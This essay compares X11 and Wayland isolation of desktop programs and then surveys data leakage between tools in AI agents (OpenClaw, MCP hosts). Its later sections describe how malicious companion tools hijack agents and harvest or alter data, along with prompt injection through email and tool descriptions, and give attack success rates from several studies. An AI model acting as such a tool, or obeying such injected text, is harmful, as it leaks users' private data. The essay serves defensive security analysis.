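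In 2025, Peter Hofmann tried running desktop programs as untrusted clients and wrote about the results, which OSNews covered that August. The extension stopped untrusted programs from recording keystrokes meant for trusted ones. Firefox ran without trouble, which is encouraging because browsers are large and complicated, but many other programs didn't work at all.

Hofmann's main objection was that there were only two classes. If he ran his browser as untrusted, he couldn't usefully run a sandboxed program beside it, because the two could spy on each other. He wanted every client isolated from every other. He also pointed out that if a program has full access to files and the network, "X11 keylogging is just one of a million concerns". This is close to Zawinski's defence of X, but it makes the limit of two classes more damaging, because sandboxed programs most need isolating on the display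 and a user would put them together in the untrusted class.

The trial also showed that untrusted clients can use little of modern X. They had access to only two other protocol extensions, so there was no 3D acceleration, programs didn't scale properly and keyboard layouts were broken.

According to OSNews, a user also can't copy text from an untrusted client and paste it anywhere else. The standard explicitly blocks pasting in the opposite direction, from trusted to untrusted clients, but its other rules can also cause this failure. The client that holds the text must write it onto the receiving client's window and then send an event. If the sender is untrusted and the receiver is trusted, the server may refuse the write and must refuse the event.

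Not every installation of the current X server can include the extension, given what Jelen found at Red Hat, although OSNews said they all do. Even where it is present, Hofmann thought it only "somewhat useful" and said that both X and its clients needed more work, including a new way to copy and paste. Thom Holwerda, who wrote the OSNews article, called the amount of work needed "astronomical". A commenter, Alfman, thought this was an exaggeration and that X could simply check permissions, for example before letting a program take a screenshot. Another commenter replied that programs would still break until their developers adapted them.

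### What better upkeep could have fixed

New protocol extensions count as insecure by default, so someone has to review each one, and perhaps strengthen it, before untrusted clients can use it. This default is sensible, but it requires continuing work that hardly anyone did. X gained new features, while untrusted clients could do little more than they could in 1996. Their lack of 3D graphics reflects that missing work, so it doesn't count against having two classes.

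Many of the crashes probably had a similar cause, since the SECURITY extension often returns an error that programs don't expect. Kahn's filter avoided some crashes by sending false replies instead. Application developers could have learned to handle the errors, and X's developers could have replaced some of them with gentler responses from Wiggins's list. Both changes depended on people running programs as untrusted and complaining when they failed. People did complain in 2004, but the distributions responded by turning the restrictions off.

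Untrusted clients could spy on each other, and maintenance alone would not have fixed that. Preventing it required more groups, as Wiggins had expected, and a way for the program that launches a client to specify the client's group.

More groups would not have fixed copy and paste, though. The standard lets two untrusted clients use each other's windows, so its rules don't prevent a paste between them. If each client had its own group and the same rules applied, that paste would fail too, unless something the user trusted carried the text between them.

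## Isolating every client and granting exceptions

To separate programs more finely than the SECURITY extension does, some developers gave the X11 server more detailed rules. Others replaced X11 with Wayland, a protocol under which programs can't reach each other's windows unless something the user trusts makes an exception.

### Detailed rules for the X server

Vendors had built stricter X servers for US government computers that held classified material. These servers labeled each window with its classification, such as "secret", and prevented programs from faking the label. *Securing The X Window System With SELinux* (Kilpatrick, Salamon and Vance, 2003) says that many of the earlier designs suited only that kind of system and were not widely used.

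The US National Security Agency funded Kilpatrick and colleagues' own study, which used SELinux, the agency's system of access rules for Linux. SELinux labels each running program and each object, and a central policy sets what programs with one label may do to objects with another. Kilpatrick and colleagues extended this to at least 15 types of object inside the X server, including windows, fonts and cursors. An administrator could then let a screenshot program copy other clients' windows without letting it send them key presses.

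They also considered giving each security domain (a group of programs with the same rights) its own X server, so that domains could not reach each other through X. They thought this would make ordinary X programs harder to use and might force the user to restart servers constantly. But they acknowledged that a single X server is large and hard to check for correctness, and that keeping separate copies of things would give more assurance than relying on the server's rules.

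Some ordinary desktop features complicated those rules. KDE and GNOME, for example, both previewed a screen saver by running it in a small window inside the settings program. This put one client's window inside another's, so the server had to apply the policy to each window separately. The window manager was a bigger problem, because its control over every window gives it "permission to subvert nearly any existing security policy".

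The X Access Control Extension (XACE) has given the standard X server a general place to attach such rules since release 7.2, according to *Security*, a page on the X.Org wiki. Walsh (2009) explains in *X Access Control Extension Specification* that the server calls any registered policy modules at each point where a request could affect security, such as looking up a window by its number. A module receives the client, the object and the kind of access, and if it returns an error, XACE stops the request. XACE has no policy of its own, so without a module every request goes ahead.

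Wiggins's design had only a few kinds of access, but the second version of XACE distinguishes reading a window's contents from asking for its size, listing the windows inside it or reading its properties. It also lets the server keep several selections under the same name and control which one each client uses. Two groups of programs could then each copy and paste within their own group without seeing the other group's text.

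For some protocol extensions, an XACE module could only refuse access completely. Walsh wrote that 3D graphics still needed securing and that modules needed more control over which events each client received.

In an undated note, *Security Ideas*, Packard wrote that the server already had access checks, which "all turn into no-ops in the default environment", and that the remaining problem was mostly how to apply them. Ordinary clients mostly use windows and other resources they created, while management programs such as window managers need broad access. He proposed putting management programs in a special operating-system group and letting the server restrict all other clients.

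The proposal would make most clients untrusted, reversing the usual arrangement under the SECURITY extension. In Packard's slides, only privileged programs could do certain things, including capturing other clients' windows and setting up global shortcuts. Accessibility tools would work again because a privileged program could still generate input. In *Hiding keyboard state*, Packard (2016) added that something with more authority than the logged-in user should grant the privilege, because otherwise any program running as the user might be able to grant it to itself. He had started modifying the SECURITY extension, but when Hofmann tried it in 2025, the extension still had only two classes of client.

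Ordinary desktops made little use of these rules. *Wayland Compositors* (Peres, 2014) reported that two popular versions of Linux, Ubuntu and Fedora, came with mandatory access controls but ran graphical applications without them. The only system Peres knew of with a real policy for all its applications was a research operating system he had helped develop.

### Xnamespace

The newest attempt is Xnamespace, an extension by Enrico Weigelt, who leads XLibre, a separately maintained version of the X server. Xnamespace divides clients into any number of groups called namespaces. According to its documentation, *Xnamespace extension v1.0*, clients in different namespaces can't send each other messages or use each other's resources, and each namespace has its own selections. One namespace, called root, has no restrictions.

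This provides the extra groups that Wiggins left for later. If each untrusted program has its own namespace, none should be able to spy on another.

A client's authentication cookie determines its namespace, so a program that can read the root namespace's cookie could connect without restrictions. The separation therefore depends on a sandbox that keeps programs from reading each other's cookies. The server reads the list of namespaces only when it starts, so a user who wants a new namespace for a newly installed program has to restart the server or have a spare one ready.

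In *RFC*, Weigelt (2025) designed the extension to imitate forbidden operations without the client noticing, because several programs crashed when the SECURITY extension denied their requests. Coopersmith (2025), of Oracle, replied in *RFC* that Trusted Solaris, a version of Oracle's operating system for classified work, had also returned fake success messages to reduce breakage. He believed the idea dated back to Sun's "Less INsecure X server" paper of 1989. Kahn's filter did something similar for the image viewer Xv. The one consistent lesson from these projects seems to be that false replies help keep old programs running.

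In March 2025, Weigelt described Xnamespace as "not practically usable yet". By mid-2026, XLibre listed it among its selected features and recommended installing XLibre from Linux distributions' packages where available. But X.Org's server is a separate project, and relations between the two are poor. According to the blog post *XLibre X server introduction*, X.Org's developers considered Weigelt's code poor and insufficiently tested and removed his access to their repository.

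### What a Wayland compositor sends to each program

Kristian Høgsberg started Wayland in 2008 while working at Red Hat. A Wayland compositor does the jobs of both the X server and the window manager. It receives input from the keyboard and mouse, decides which window each event is for, and combines the windows into the picture on the screen.

When the user presses a key, the compositor sends it to the focused window. No request in Wayland's core protocol lets a program register for key presses in another program's window. Hugl's proposed change to Wayland's documentation, *protocol*, states that the compositor must not send key events to an unfocused window. The compositor may still report modifier keys such as Ctrl, so that a program can handle a Ctrl-click in an unfocused window. Another program might therefore learn that the user is holding Ctrl, but not which letter they press with it.

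Screen contents are protected differently. Each program draws its own window in a block of memory and passes that block only to the compositor, so other programs can't copy what it contains.

Isolating clients works only if the underlying graphics system also protects graphics memory. Peres described an older way of sharing this memory that gave each block a 32-bit number. Another program running as the same user could guess the number and then read or change the picture. A newer method passes access directly from one program to another. Høgsberg told Peres that Wayland's graphics code had used this method for some time and that version 10.0 of the graphics library Mesa had made it secure.

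Peres compared X11 and Wayland on confidentiality (other programs can't read the data), integrity (they can't fake or alter it) and availability (they can't take over the keyboard or screen). In his 2014 assessment, X11 provided none of these for input, and only the integrity of what is on the screen could be fixed. Wayland provided all three for both input and output.

He also noted a way around Wayland's input protection. A hostile program that can change how other programs start can load its own code into them, and that code receives whatever they receive, as Maarten Baert had demonstrated. The attack needs access to the user's settings or files, so Zawinski's old defence of X11 applies here too.

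### Asking for a screenshot

Some programs still need to see or control more than their own windows. Many do this through desktop portals, services that accept a program's request, usually ask the user, and then provide access. Flatpak, a system for distributing sandboxed Linux applications, relies on portals, but programs outside Flatpak can use them too.

When someone shares a presentation in a video call, the call program asks the screencast portal for a session. The user picks a window or monitor, and the program gets a live stream of it. Flatpak's *libportal Reference Manual* describes separate portals for taking a single screenshot and for controlling the desktop remotely. A program that needs to click or type for the user must request remote control. According to Flatpak's *Remote Desktop*, this request typically opens a dialog where the user chooses the input devices and, if the program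 requests it, the screen content to share.

By default, the permission ends with the session, but a program can ask to keep it for as long as the program is running or until the user revokes it. With the second option, the program gets a token for restoring the session later. This saves the user from answering the same question every day, but the program keeps access that the user may forget about.

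Peres had warned about this kind of access in 2014. If a badly written program holds a permission, a malicious one may be able to use that permission through it, which makes the first program a confused deputy. He preferred the system to infer what the user wants from their actions. For example, pressing the Print Screen key could start the screenshot program and give it access for that one picture.

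He considered prompts a last resort because studies showed that people always agree to them unless they appear very rarely. He also wanted a compositor-controlled icon that would show which programs were using special access and let the user withdraw it. The icon would have resembled the small window in Wiggins's security manager.

### X programs under Wayland

Many programs still support only the X11 protocol. On a Wayland desktop they connect to Xwayland, an X server that runs as a client of the compositor. Their windows appear beside all the others, but programs that share an Xwayland server are still not isolated from one another.

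pixelfairy (2016), in *legacy X server isolation*, tried this on Fedora 24 and found that a standard X diagnostic program could read what the user typed into other X programs. It should not be able to read typing in a Wayland program, because the compositor doesn't send those keys to Xwayland. A user with a Wayland terminal and two X programs would therefore have protected the terminal but not the X programs from each other.

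pixelfairy suggested starting a separate X server for each X program. Kilpatrick and colleagues had rejected a similar arrangement, but it would be less awkward here because the compositor can put windows from several Xwayland servers on the same screen. The password manager KeePassX would still lose its ability to type passwords directly into other X programs. pixelfairy hoped that a protected clipboard could do that job.

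X11 compatibility has also led to exceptions in Wayland itself. X programs can take exclusive hold of the keyboard, but the core Wayland protocol has no equivalent. wayland.app's *XWayland keyboard grabbing* documents an extra protocol, meant only for Xwayland, for requesting all keyboard events for a window even when the window isn't focused. KDE's Plasma desktop has an option, off by default, that restores global shortcuts and generated input for X programs.

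### What developers had to rebuild

Wayland took away access that many useful programs had relied on, and developers had to provide another way to do each job.

| Job | Who could do it under X11 | Usual way under Wayland |
|---|---|---|
| Moving and framing windows | The window manager, an ordinary client | The compositor |
| Taking a screenshot | Any client | Screenshot portal |
| Recording or sharing the screen | Any client | Screencast portal |
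| Receiving a global shortcut | Any client | Global shortcuts portal |
| Typing or clicking for the user | Any client | Remote desktop portal |

The replacements came slowly. In a KDE forum thread, *Questions about UI automation on KWin Wayland*, one participant explained that adding a missing ability means proposing a protocol, getting it through review, and building support for it in a compositor and a portal. They sympathised with application developers who didn't want to "wait 5 years" to position a pop-up window.

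A user in the same thread wanted an option to bypass the security features at their own risk. The participant thought one should probably exist eventually, but worried that application developers would tell everyone to turn it on. They pointed to systems where programs already tell users how to grant them broad accessibility permissions, which undoes much of the protection. They preferred a separate permission for each ability, such as reading the keyboard or using the webcam.

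Support also differs between desktops because each one needs a program called a backend to carry out portal requests. According to ArchWiki's *XDG Desktop Portal*, users of the Sway compositor may need one backend for screen sharing and another for whatever the first lacks. Application developers can't assume that every Wayland desktop has the same portals.

KDE's *Going all-in on a Wayland future* (2025) said that accessibility in Plasma was "generally on par with the X11 session". Screen readers, zooming and help with pressing keys worked, and some features were better than before. But KDE acknowledged that third-party accessibility features might be worse in some respects. Even if this affects few people, it could matter a great deal to someone whose tool has no substitute. Most screenshot and screen-sharing programs had already adapted, and KDE listed several tools for automating the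 desktop.

### AI agents that operate a desktop

Some AI agents use a computer much as a person does. They take a screenshot, choose a button or text field, then move the pointer or type. This lets them operate programs that have no other interface for software. X11 suits them well because an agent's program, once connected, can capture the screen and produce input without needing permission.

The remote desktop portal offers both of these abilities under Wayland. Its consent dialog is a nuisance for an agent that should start work while nobody is at the computer, but a permission that lasts until the user revokes it can solve this. The developer still has to write code for the portal and check that each desktop supports it.

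There is little public evidence on how well desktop agents work with Wayland in 2026. In an Ubuntu forum thread, *AI automation incompatibility with Wayland*, one user objected to dropping X11 because they expected agents that operate the screen to become common. The user kept an X11 session available at login for automation. However, their working examples were scripts without AI, so the complaint shows that existing automation can depend on X11 but doesn't establish that agents can't run on Wayland. Some of the automation tools listed in the KDE announcement can generate input or control windows, so the basic abilities exist at least on Plasma.

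A desktop agent still gets broad access through the portal. The user can limit what the agent sees by sharing only one window, but the portal adds the agent's clicks and key presses to the desktop's general input, so they can go to other windows. An agent with permission to fill in a form in the browser might also type into a terminal. If the user also shares a whole monitor, the agent has much of the power of an X11 client. The main improvement over X11 is that the user has to give this power to a particular program, so a game on the same desktop doesn't get it as well.

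### Could X11 have been repaired?

Some X11 supporters think Wayland was unnecessary. *X11 myth* describes a change of a few lines to the X server and includes a video in which a keylogger can read only what the user types into its own windows. Other programs need no changes, and the window manager can keep its access to every key. *X11 myth* also argues that X11 can be more secure than Wayland, because XACE and SELinux provide mandatory access control while Wayland "has no security model at all".

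Peres, by contrast, thought X11 was almost impossible to fix. In his opinion, blocking the dangerous operations would break too many legitimate programs and violate the protocol. Allowing only legitimate programs to use those operations wouldn't help, because so many needed them.

He overstated this, since Kahn's filter blocked many of those operations in 1995 and plenty of programs ran through it. Packard also observed that ordinary clients rarely use each other's resources. The modified server in the video is further evidence that someone could stop the simplest form of keystroke recording without rewriting X11. But it didn't address screen capture or show that a whole desktop with input methods and accessibility tools would keep working.

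The main obstacle to fixing X11 was getting people to accept broken programs. A distribution that turned on strict rules could turn them off again when a program crashed, as Debian did with untrusted forwarding, so application developers had no reason to adapt. The participant in the KDE thread said "any change to the X server broke scores of important apps". Wayland broke many of the same programs, but no setting restored full X11 access, so developers had to adapt or leave their programs in Xwayland. A stricter X server could have had the same effect if the main desktops had all adopted it and refused to go back, but they never did, even though XACE had been available since release 7.2.

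Wayland's core protocol keeps one program's keystrokes from other programs by default, so the complaint that Wayland has no security model is wrong about the core protocol. It is partly right about exceptions, because a compositor can add its own interfaces, including ones that let programs capture the screen, and its developers decide who may use them. Peres saw this problem early and proposed Wayland Security Modules, a shared library that compositors would call when a program requested special access. The library would return accept, deny or ask the user, much as a policy module does under XACE. As of February 2014, design of the library had not started.

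Portals give programs a common way to ask for access, but the user's protection still depends on the compositor not giving every program the same access by another route. X11 with a well-written SELinux policy might therefore be safer than Wayland with a permissive compositor, but Wayland is safer for someone who installs an ordinary desktop and keeps the defaults.

A few developers are still trying to bring isolation to X11. OSNews' *Phoenix a modern X server written in Zig* describes a new X server that will isolate applications and support only what programs from roughly the last 20 years need. Like a Wayland compositor, it will combine the windows itself.

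### The move to Wayland by late 2026

GNOME removed its X11 session code in version 50, and KDE did the same in Plasma 6.8, released on 14 October 2026. Holwerda (2026) noted in *KDE Plasma 6.8 released* that X programs would still run through Xwayland and that KDE's own applications would still work on X11 desktops.

The move from X11 to Wayland took a long time. *EX-11*, a June 2026 post by the KDE developer Edmundson, recalls a talk about the move 15 years earlier, where the answer to when it would finish was "It's done when it's done!" According to KDE's figures, more than 95% of Plasma 6.6 users were on Wayland. The share was about 76% with the inclusion of users still on Plasma 5.27, a release about three years old in which Wayland wasn't the default. Even if all the Plasma 5.27 users were on X11, they would have to make up about a fifth of the total to lower the share that far.

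Edmundson warned that some people would have to change their scripts, tools or ways of working. KDE will support its last X11 session into early 2027, and AlmaLinux 9, which includes an older version, is supported until 2032. Xfce, a smaller desktop, is building a Wayland compositor but said in 2026 that it would keep its X11 session as long as developers were willing to maintain it.

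## How data passes between tools in an AI agent

A Wayland compositor isolates programs from each other by never sending one program's keystrokes to another. An agent host can likewise send each tool only the calls meant for it. But the results of all those calls go to one language model, which can copy data from one tool's result when it writes a call to another.

This applies to tools that run as separate services. Some hosts instead load plugins into their own process, where a plugin can take data from the host without involving the model.

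### Plugins inside the host

OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, runs on its owner's machine. People send it requests through chat apps, and it can read files, run commands and use their online accounts. Its central program, the gateway, holds the agent's connections, settings and credentials.

A native plugin is code that the gateway loads into itself. According to OpenClaw's documentation, native plugins run without a sandbox and have "the same process-level trust boundary as core code". A malicious plugin can therefore do whatever the gateway can do. For example, a travel plugin could get at the user's mail by searching the gateway for the mail credentials, without sending the model a request that it might refuse.

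OpenClaw's developers consider this a design choice. GitLab's *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf* (2026) records a March 2026 advisory clarifying that plugins count as trusted code, including when they run commands. In a list of disclaimers, OpenClaw adds that no comparable agent sandboxes native plugins. This is probably too broad, since at least one similar agent, IronClaw, runs some tools in a sandbox.

The same list includes the statement "One gateway is one trust domain", and OpenClaw's *Security trust model* explains that a gateway supports one operator, or a team whose members trust each other. By default, any unsandboxed agent with tools can read and search the sessions of every other agent on the gateway, including other users' transcripts, and can send those agents messages. Sandboxing an agent limits what it can read, but unsandboxed agents can still read its transcripts. X11's SECURITY extension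 had the same one-way protection, because trusted clients could still spy on untrusted ones.

An operator can narrow these defaults, for example by letting each agent read only its own sessions. The documentation recommends that people who don't trust each other use separate gateways, ideally on separate machines or at least under separate user accounts.

OpenClaw deals with bad plugins mainly by screening them before installation. Its *v2026.8.1* release notes describe a security audit that shows users a result of Safe, Review or Blocked before they install a plugin or skill from ClawHub, the project's marketplace. Users can't install a blocked release, but they can install one marked Review after the ordinary confirmation. Like Ubuntu's staff review of X11 snaps, the audit may keep out a harmful package, but it doesn't restrict what a package can do once installed.

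A tool can have similar access without running inside the host's process. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, note that desktop AI applications have the rights of the user who installed them, and that a local MCP server runs directly on the user's system. Unless something confines it, the server could open the user's files itself. Zawinski's defence of X11 applies here, because a program that can already read the user's mail folder gains little from tricking a model into sending it the mail.

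### Separate services and one shared context

A tool that runs on its supplier's own computers, or in a sandbox, has no access to the host's memory or the user's files, so any information it gets about the user's other tools has to come through the host.

MCP's principle that servers should not "see into" one another applies to data passing between tools. According to Model Context Protocol, the host keeps the full conversation, gives each server only the information it needs and controls any interaction between servers. The July 2026 version, Model Context Protocol (2026), has the same principle.

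The host has to enforce any limits on how data passes between tools. The protocol defines the messages between a host and a server, so a mail server, for example, can't check what the host does with an email after returning it. The November 2025 specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), says that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". Those principles cover more than data passing and include user consent. The specification tells developers to build access controls and data protections into their own software.

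Users can't tell from the word "plugin" which arrangement they have. In OpenClaw, a native plugin is code that runs inside the gateway, while *Security & Privacy*, OpenAI's guidance for plugin developers, covers tools on MCP servers. OpenClaw can also connect to MCP servers, so one installation may use both. A native plugin could then probably read what an MCP server returns, because the result passes through the gateway's process.

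### Booking a trip

Suppose an assistant has three tools from unrelated suppliers, for mail, calendar and travel bookings. Each runs as a separate service. The user asks the assistant to book a trip from Dublin to a conference in Lisbon, using the details in an email and avoiding clashes with events in the calendar.

| Tool | What it receives | What it returns to the context |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | A search for "Lisbon conference" | The invitation, with dates, and a manager's message approving up to €1,200 |
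| Calendar | A request for events from 3 to 8 May | Two meetings, and a hospital appointment on the afternoon of 7 May |
| Travel | The two cities, the dates and the traveller's name | Flights, hotels and prices |

The model sees everything in the last column, along with the user's request and the descriptions of all three tools. If all goes well, the travel company never learns about the hospital appointment or the €1,200 limit. Knowing the limit would help the company commercially, because it could raise its price to match.

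The model writes each call from its context, which contains all the tool descriptions and the results of earlier calls. MCP's principle prevents any server from receiving the context itself, but it doesn't determine which parts the model may copy into a call. The host could send every call to the right server and show no server another's traffic, and a call to the travel tool could still contain the hospital appointment.

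The model might include the appointment by mistake, perhaps to explain why the user needs an early flight. It might also include it because the travel tool's description asks for other appointments to avoid clashes. That request sounds reasonable and may be honest.

The host can't block all data from moving between tools, because the assistant can't book anything unless the conference dates get from the mail tool to the travel tool. A useful rule would have to let the dates through and block the appointment from passing, although both are ordinary text and both affect the choice of flight.

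A tool's results can only affect later calls, but its description is in the context from the start. The travel tool's description could therefore influence how the model searches the user's mail even if the model never calls the travel tool. Anyone who can email the user can also attempt a prompt injection, even if they aren't one of the three suppliers.

OpenClaw can keep passwords and keys out of the context by giving the model an encrypted stand-in for each one. An optional proxy replaces the stand-in with the real value when the agent sends a request to an approved address. OpenClaw says that a fully compromised context then "holds nothing worth exfiltrating". This may be true of credentials, but the context would still contain the appointment and the budget.

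A person who approves each call might catch a leak. Li and Gao examined four MCP hosts: the code editors Cursor and Windsurf, the coding assistant Cline, and Claude Desktop. The hosts ask the user to confirm each call by default, but can also run tools automatically. Some displays hide a call's inputs unless the user expands them. Even a user who reads the inputs has to decide whether a travel company needs to know about Thursday afternoon.

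### Companion tools that collect data

*Les Dissonances* (Li, Liao and Cui, 2025) tested whether one tool could get another's data through the model. The tools came from the public collections of LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular frameworks for building agents. In both frameworks, a tool can't directly read another tool's results.

Researchers collected 281 tools between October 2024 and March 2025 and were able to run 66 of them, after excluding those that needed a paid account or a complicated setup. For each one, a program called Chord wrote a malicious companion tool that seemed useful alongside the target, for example by offering to prepare its input or check its output. Chord then gave both tools to a test agent running GPT-4o, set it a task that needed the target, and recorded what happened.

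Chord tested the companion before and after the target, with five rounds in each position. Hijacking meant the agent called the companion next to the target when the user hadn't asked for it. Harvesting meant the companion obtained data connected with the target's work, and polluting meant it changed the target's input or output.

| Effect | LangChain (37 tools) | LlamaIndex (29 tools) | All 66 |
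|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking | 27 | 23 | 50 |
| Harvesting | 27 | 21 | 48 |
| Polluting | 22 | 23 | 45 |

Li and colleagues report totals of 75% for hijacking, 72% for harvesting and 68% for polluting. Their introduction presents the last two as shares of the tools that could be hijacked, but judging by the counts, all three are shares of the full 66. As shares of the 50 hijacked tools, harvesting and polluting would be 96% and 90%. Once the agent had accepted the companion, the companion could usually do harm.

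A tool counted as vulnerable if an attack succeeded in at least one of five rounds, whether the companion ran before or after it. For LangChain tools, the median success rate for harvesting was 100% when the companion ran before the target and 30% when it ran after. For LlamaIndex tools, the medians were 80% and 60%.

One of the hand-built examples resembles the Lisbon trip. A tool for travel assistants offered to check the location the user had entered, and it also received the user's current address whenever the agent knew it. Another tool inflated stock price data by 10% before the agent passed it on. In one of Chord's tests, a request for Netflix's share price became a request for Nike's.

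A tool's supplier can also benefit without seeing any private data, by steering the model to choose its tool, which could take business from a rival supplier. Li and colleagues gave the model Qwen2.5 a choice between Google's search tool and a malicious one whose description promised quick answers. The model chose the malicious one for all 30 questions. In further tests, Llama 3.1 was least affected by such descriptions, although it tended to pick whichever tool came first in the list.

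Li and colleagues then added four earlier defences, one at a time, and repeated the attacks on ten of the hijacked tools. When the companion ran first, harvesting succeeded 49% of the time without a defence and between 50% and 59% of the time with one. Ten tools are too few to conclude that the defences made harvesting more likely, but the defences clearly didn't help much when the companion ran first. Removing tools that seemed unnecessary for the task worked best against hijacking, though it sometimes removed the tool the user needed.

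The defence most relevant to the trip was a filter that removed unnecessary data from each call. It had little effect because the companions requested data that fitted the task. A filter can easily remove a medical record from a call to a weather tool, but it is much harder to judge whether a travel tool needs the user's appointments.

GPT-4o was already an old model by 2026, and newer ones may be more careful. Li and colleagues expected the reverse. They found that models with stronger reasoning were usually more vulnerable, because they were better at working out how the companion related to its target.

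Li and Gao found the conditions for similar attacks in MCP hosts. Each host sent the descriptions from all connected servers to one model and ran the tool the model chose without independently checking the choice. Sometimes the model chose a tool that no longer existed but still appeared in the conversation, and the host tried to run it. Li and Gao tested each host with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, except Claude Desktop, which supported only the Claude model. They repeated each experiment five times for each pair of host and model to establish that the attacks were possible, not to estimate how often they would succeed.

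### SafeClawArena

In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested complete agents so they could compare attacks by plugins with attacks that depend on the model. Their test set, SafeClawArena, has 406 tasks. They ran it on OpenClaw and two related platforms, NemoClaw and SeClaw, with five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for 15 combinations.

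Each task ran in a fresh copy of the real platform containing fake credentials with unique markers. For many tasks, a program looked for the markers in nine places where they shouldn't appear, such as outgoing messages and log files. For tasks with hidden instructions, the program checked whether the agent had done what the attacker wanted instead of what the user had asked.

Overall, attacks succeeded between 20% and 70% of the time, depending on the platform and model. Malicious plugins succeeded every time on OpenClaw and NemoClaw, with all five models, because the plugin's code ran inside the gateway and never went through the model. They never succeeded on SeClaw, because it doesn't load plugins bundled with skills, even harmless ones.

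The other attacks depended much more on the model. The table gives the success rate on OpenClaw first and on SeClaw second.

| Attack | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious plugin | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% |
| Leaking credentials through tools, messages or logs | 68%, 14% | 32%, 41% | 8%, 17% |
| Instructions hidden in a document | 61%, 26% | 58%, 71% | 17%, 23% |

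Changing the model made no difference to the plugin attack, but on OpenClaw it changed the credential leak rate from 68% to 8%. A better model can reduce leaks between separate tools, where the model passes the data, but it can't protect data that a plugin can read directly.

SeClaw's other protections helped GPT-5.4 a great deal, but both other models in the table had higher attack rates on SeClaw. Niu and colleagues think one reason is the form of its tool calls. To send a notification on OpenClaw, the model writes free text and can leave a credential out. SeClaw uses a call with required fields, and some models fill a field with the real credential.

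Each credential-leak task also has a security score, 1 − Σ*w*ₖ, where *w*ₖ is the weight of each leaked credential. A database password weighs more than an application token. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.67 on OpenClaw and 0.94 on SeClaw, so SeClaw scored better even though its attack rate was roughly double. The low score on OpenClaw also means that many partial leaks did not count as successful attacks, so the 8% in the table makes the model look safer than it was.

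NemoClaw runs its gateway and its tool executor as separate processes under different users. This made little difference. The average attack rate across the five models was 52%, compared with 53% or 54% on OpenClaw and 35% on SeClaw. Separating processes can stop one program from reading another's memory, but the secrets in these tests mostly leaked through tool calls that the platform allowed or through plugins already inside the gateway.

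### No isolation between tools in four agents

In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) checked four agents for the protections an operating system provides. They chose the most popular agent of each type. OpenClaw is for general use, IronClaw focuses on security, Nanobot has a small codebase, and NemoClaw runs an existing agent inside a protective wrapper.

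None of the four agents isolated one tool's work from another's. When an agent called several tools in turn, it kept all the intermediate results in one context, where a faulty or malicious tool's output could affect the next call. Some separation happened by accident when an agent summarized a long conversation, but Pirch and colleagues found no deliberate policy of isolating tools.

IronClaw shows that a sandbox for each tool doesn't solve this. When it calls a tool directly, it runs the tool in a sandbox that can access only the agent's workspace and approved web addresses, which protects the user's other files. The sandbox doesn't cover tools on MCP servers, and even a sandboxed tool returns its results to the shared context. A travel tool in IronClaw's sandbox couldn't open the calendar file, but the model could still include a calendar entry in the tool's input.

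Four agents can't represent every host, and Pirch and colleagues deliberately left out coding agents, which they thought had tighter controls. But their sample includes an agent designed to be secure and a wrapper designed to add security, so the lack of isolation wasn't just a result of choosing carelessly built products.

### Interference without an attacker

Tools can interfere with each other even if all their suppliers are honest. Microsoft's 2025 *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* uses the term "tool-space interference" for cases where the presence of reasonable tools or agents together makes a system less effective. Tasks may take longer, cost more, or fail.

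Microsoft's example is Magentic-One, a team of agents that can browse the web and use a command line. If a developer adds an MCP server as a third way to work with the code-hosting site GitHub, the team must choose between the three at every step. If one agent switches to a different branch of the code in the browser, the command line stays on the old branch, and another agent may keep working there. This mismatch can happen without an attack, even though each method works by itself.

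To see how common the conditions for this were, the researchers started MCP servers from two public registries and examined 1,470 of them. They found 775 tools whose names clashed with another tool's. The most common name was "search", which 32 servers used. In the trip example, the mail and travel tools might both be named "search", and a host that didn't tell them apart could send a query about the user's mail to the travel company. Some software avoids the mix-up by adding a prefix to each name or by stopping with an error.

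Tools also share limited space in the context. Microsoft's program successfully called 1,312 tools, and half of them returned 98 tokens or fewer on average (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). The tool with the longest output returned an average of 557,766 tokens, more than GPT-5 could take in at once. If the travel tool returned every hotel in Lisbon, the host might have to drop or shorten the calendar results, and the model could then book a flight during the hospital appointment. An X11 client can likewise use up the server's memory, a form of denial of service that the SECURITY extension did not solve.

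Errors can mislead a model in a similar way. GPT-4.1 judged that 3,536 of 5,983 tool results not marked as errors described an error in their text. A model that mistakes such a message for real data may pass it to the next tool.

These numbers describe individual servers. Microsoft didn't connect the servers in realistic combinations and count the failed tasks, so we can't tell from the survey how often the conditions for interference lead to actual interference. Many popular services also required a login, which limited what the researchers could test.

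Keeping suppliers from reading each other's data would not fix any of these problems. The two "search" tools would still have the same name even if neither supplier knew the other existed.

### How often does this cause harm?

Attack rates from a laboratory don't answer this. For a malicious tool, the chance that an ordinary task ends in harm is roughly

P(tool present) × P(task gives it an opening) × P(attack succeeds),

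where each probability assumes that the previous condition holds. The experiments mainly measure the third. Li and colleagues installed the malicious companion themselves and wrote tasks that suited it, and Niu and colleagues planted the credentials and the attacks. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it sets the first two probabilities close to 1.

How safe a model looks depends heavily on which attacks researchers choose and what software surrounds the model. In *AutoRedClaw* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave in to no more than 1% of attacks in two older test sets for agents that use tools. In a newer set designed for agents like OpenClaw, attacks on OpenAI's coding agent Codex succeeded 65% of the time. In SafeClawArena, attacks on GPT-5.4 running in OpenClaw succeeded 70% of the time overall.

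There is some evidence about the first probability. Niu and colleagues cite reports of more than 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub, so people do publish harmful components. But that count doesn't measure how many people installed one. Pirch and colleagues put the number of available skills at over a million, but their figure covers several marketplaces and possibly a different date, so dividing one figure by the other wouldn't give a reliable rate.

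Li and Gao collected 67,057 MCP servers from six registries. They checked the descriptions and code of those from four of the registries and found 18 servers with suspicious descriptions and 833 with programming flaws that an attacker could exploit. The low count of suspicious descriptions is encouraging, but it covers only what a scan of published descriptions could detect. Li and colleagues showed that a tool can load a harmless description at first and fetch a different one later.

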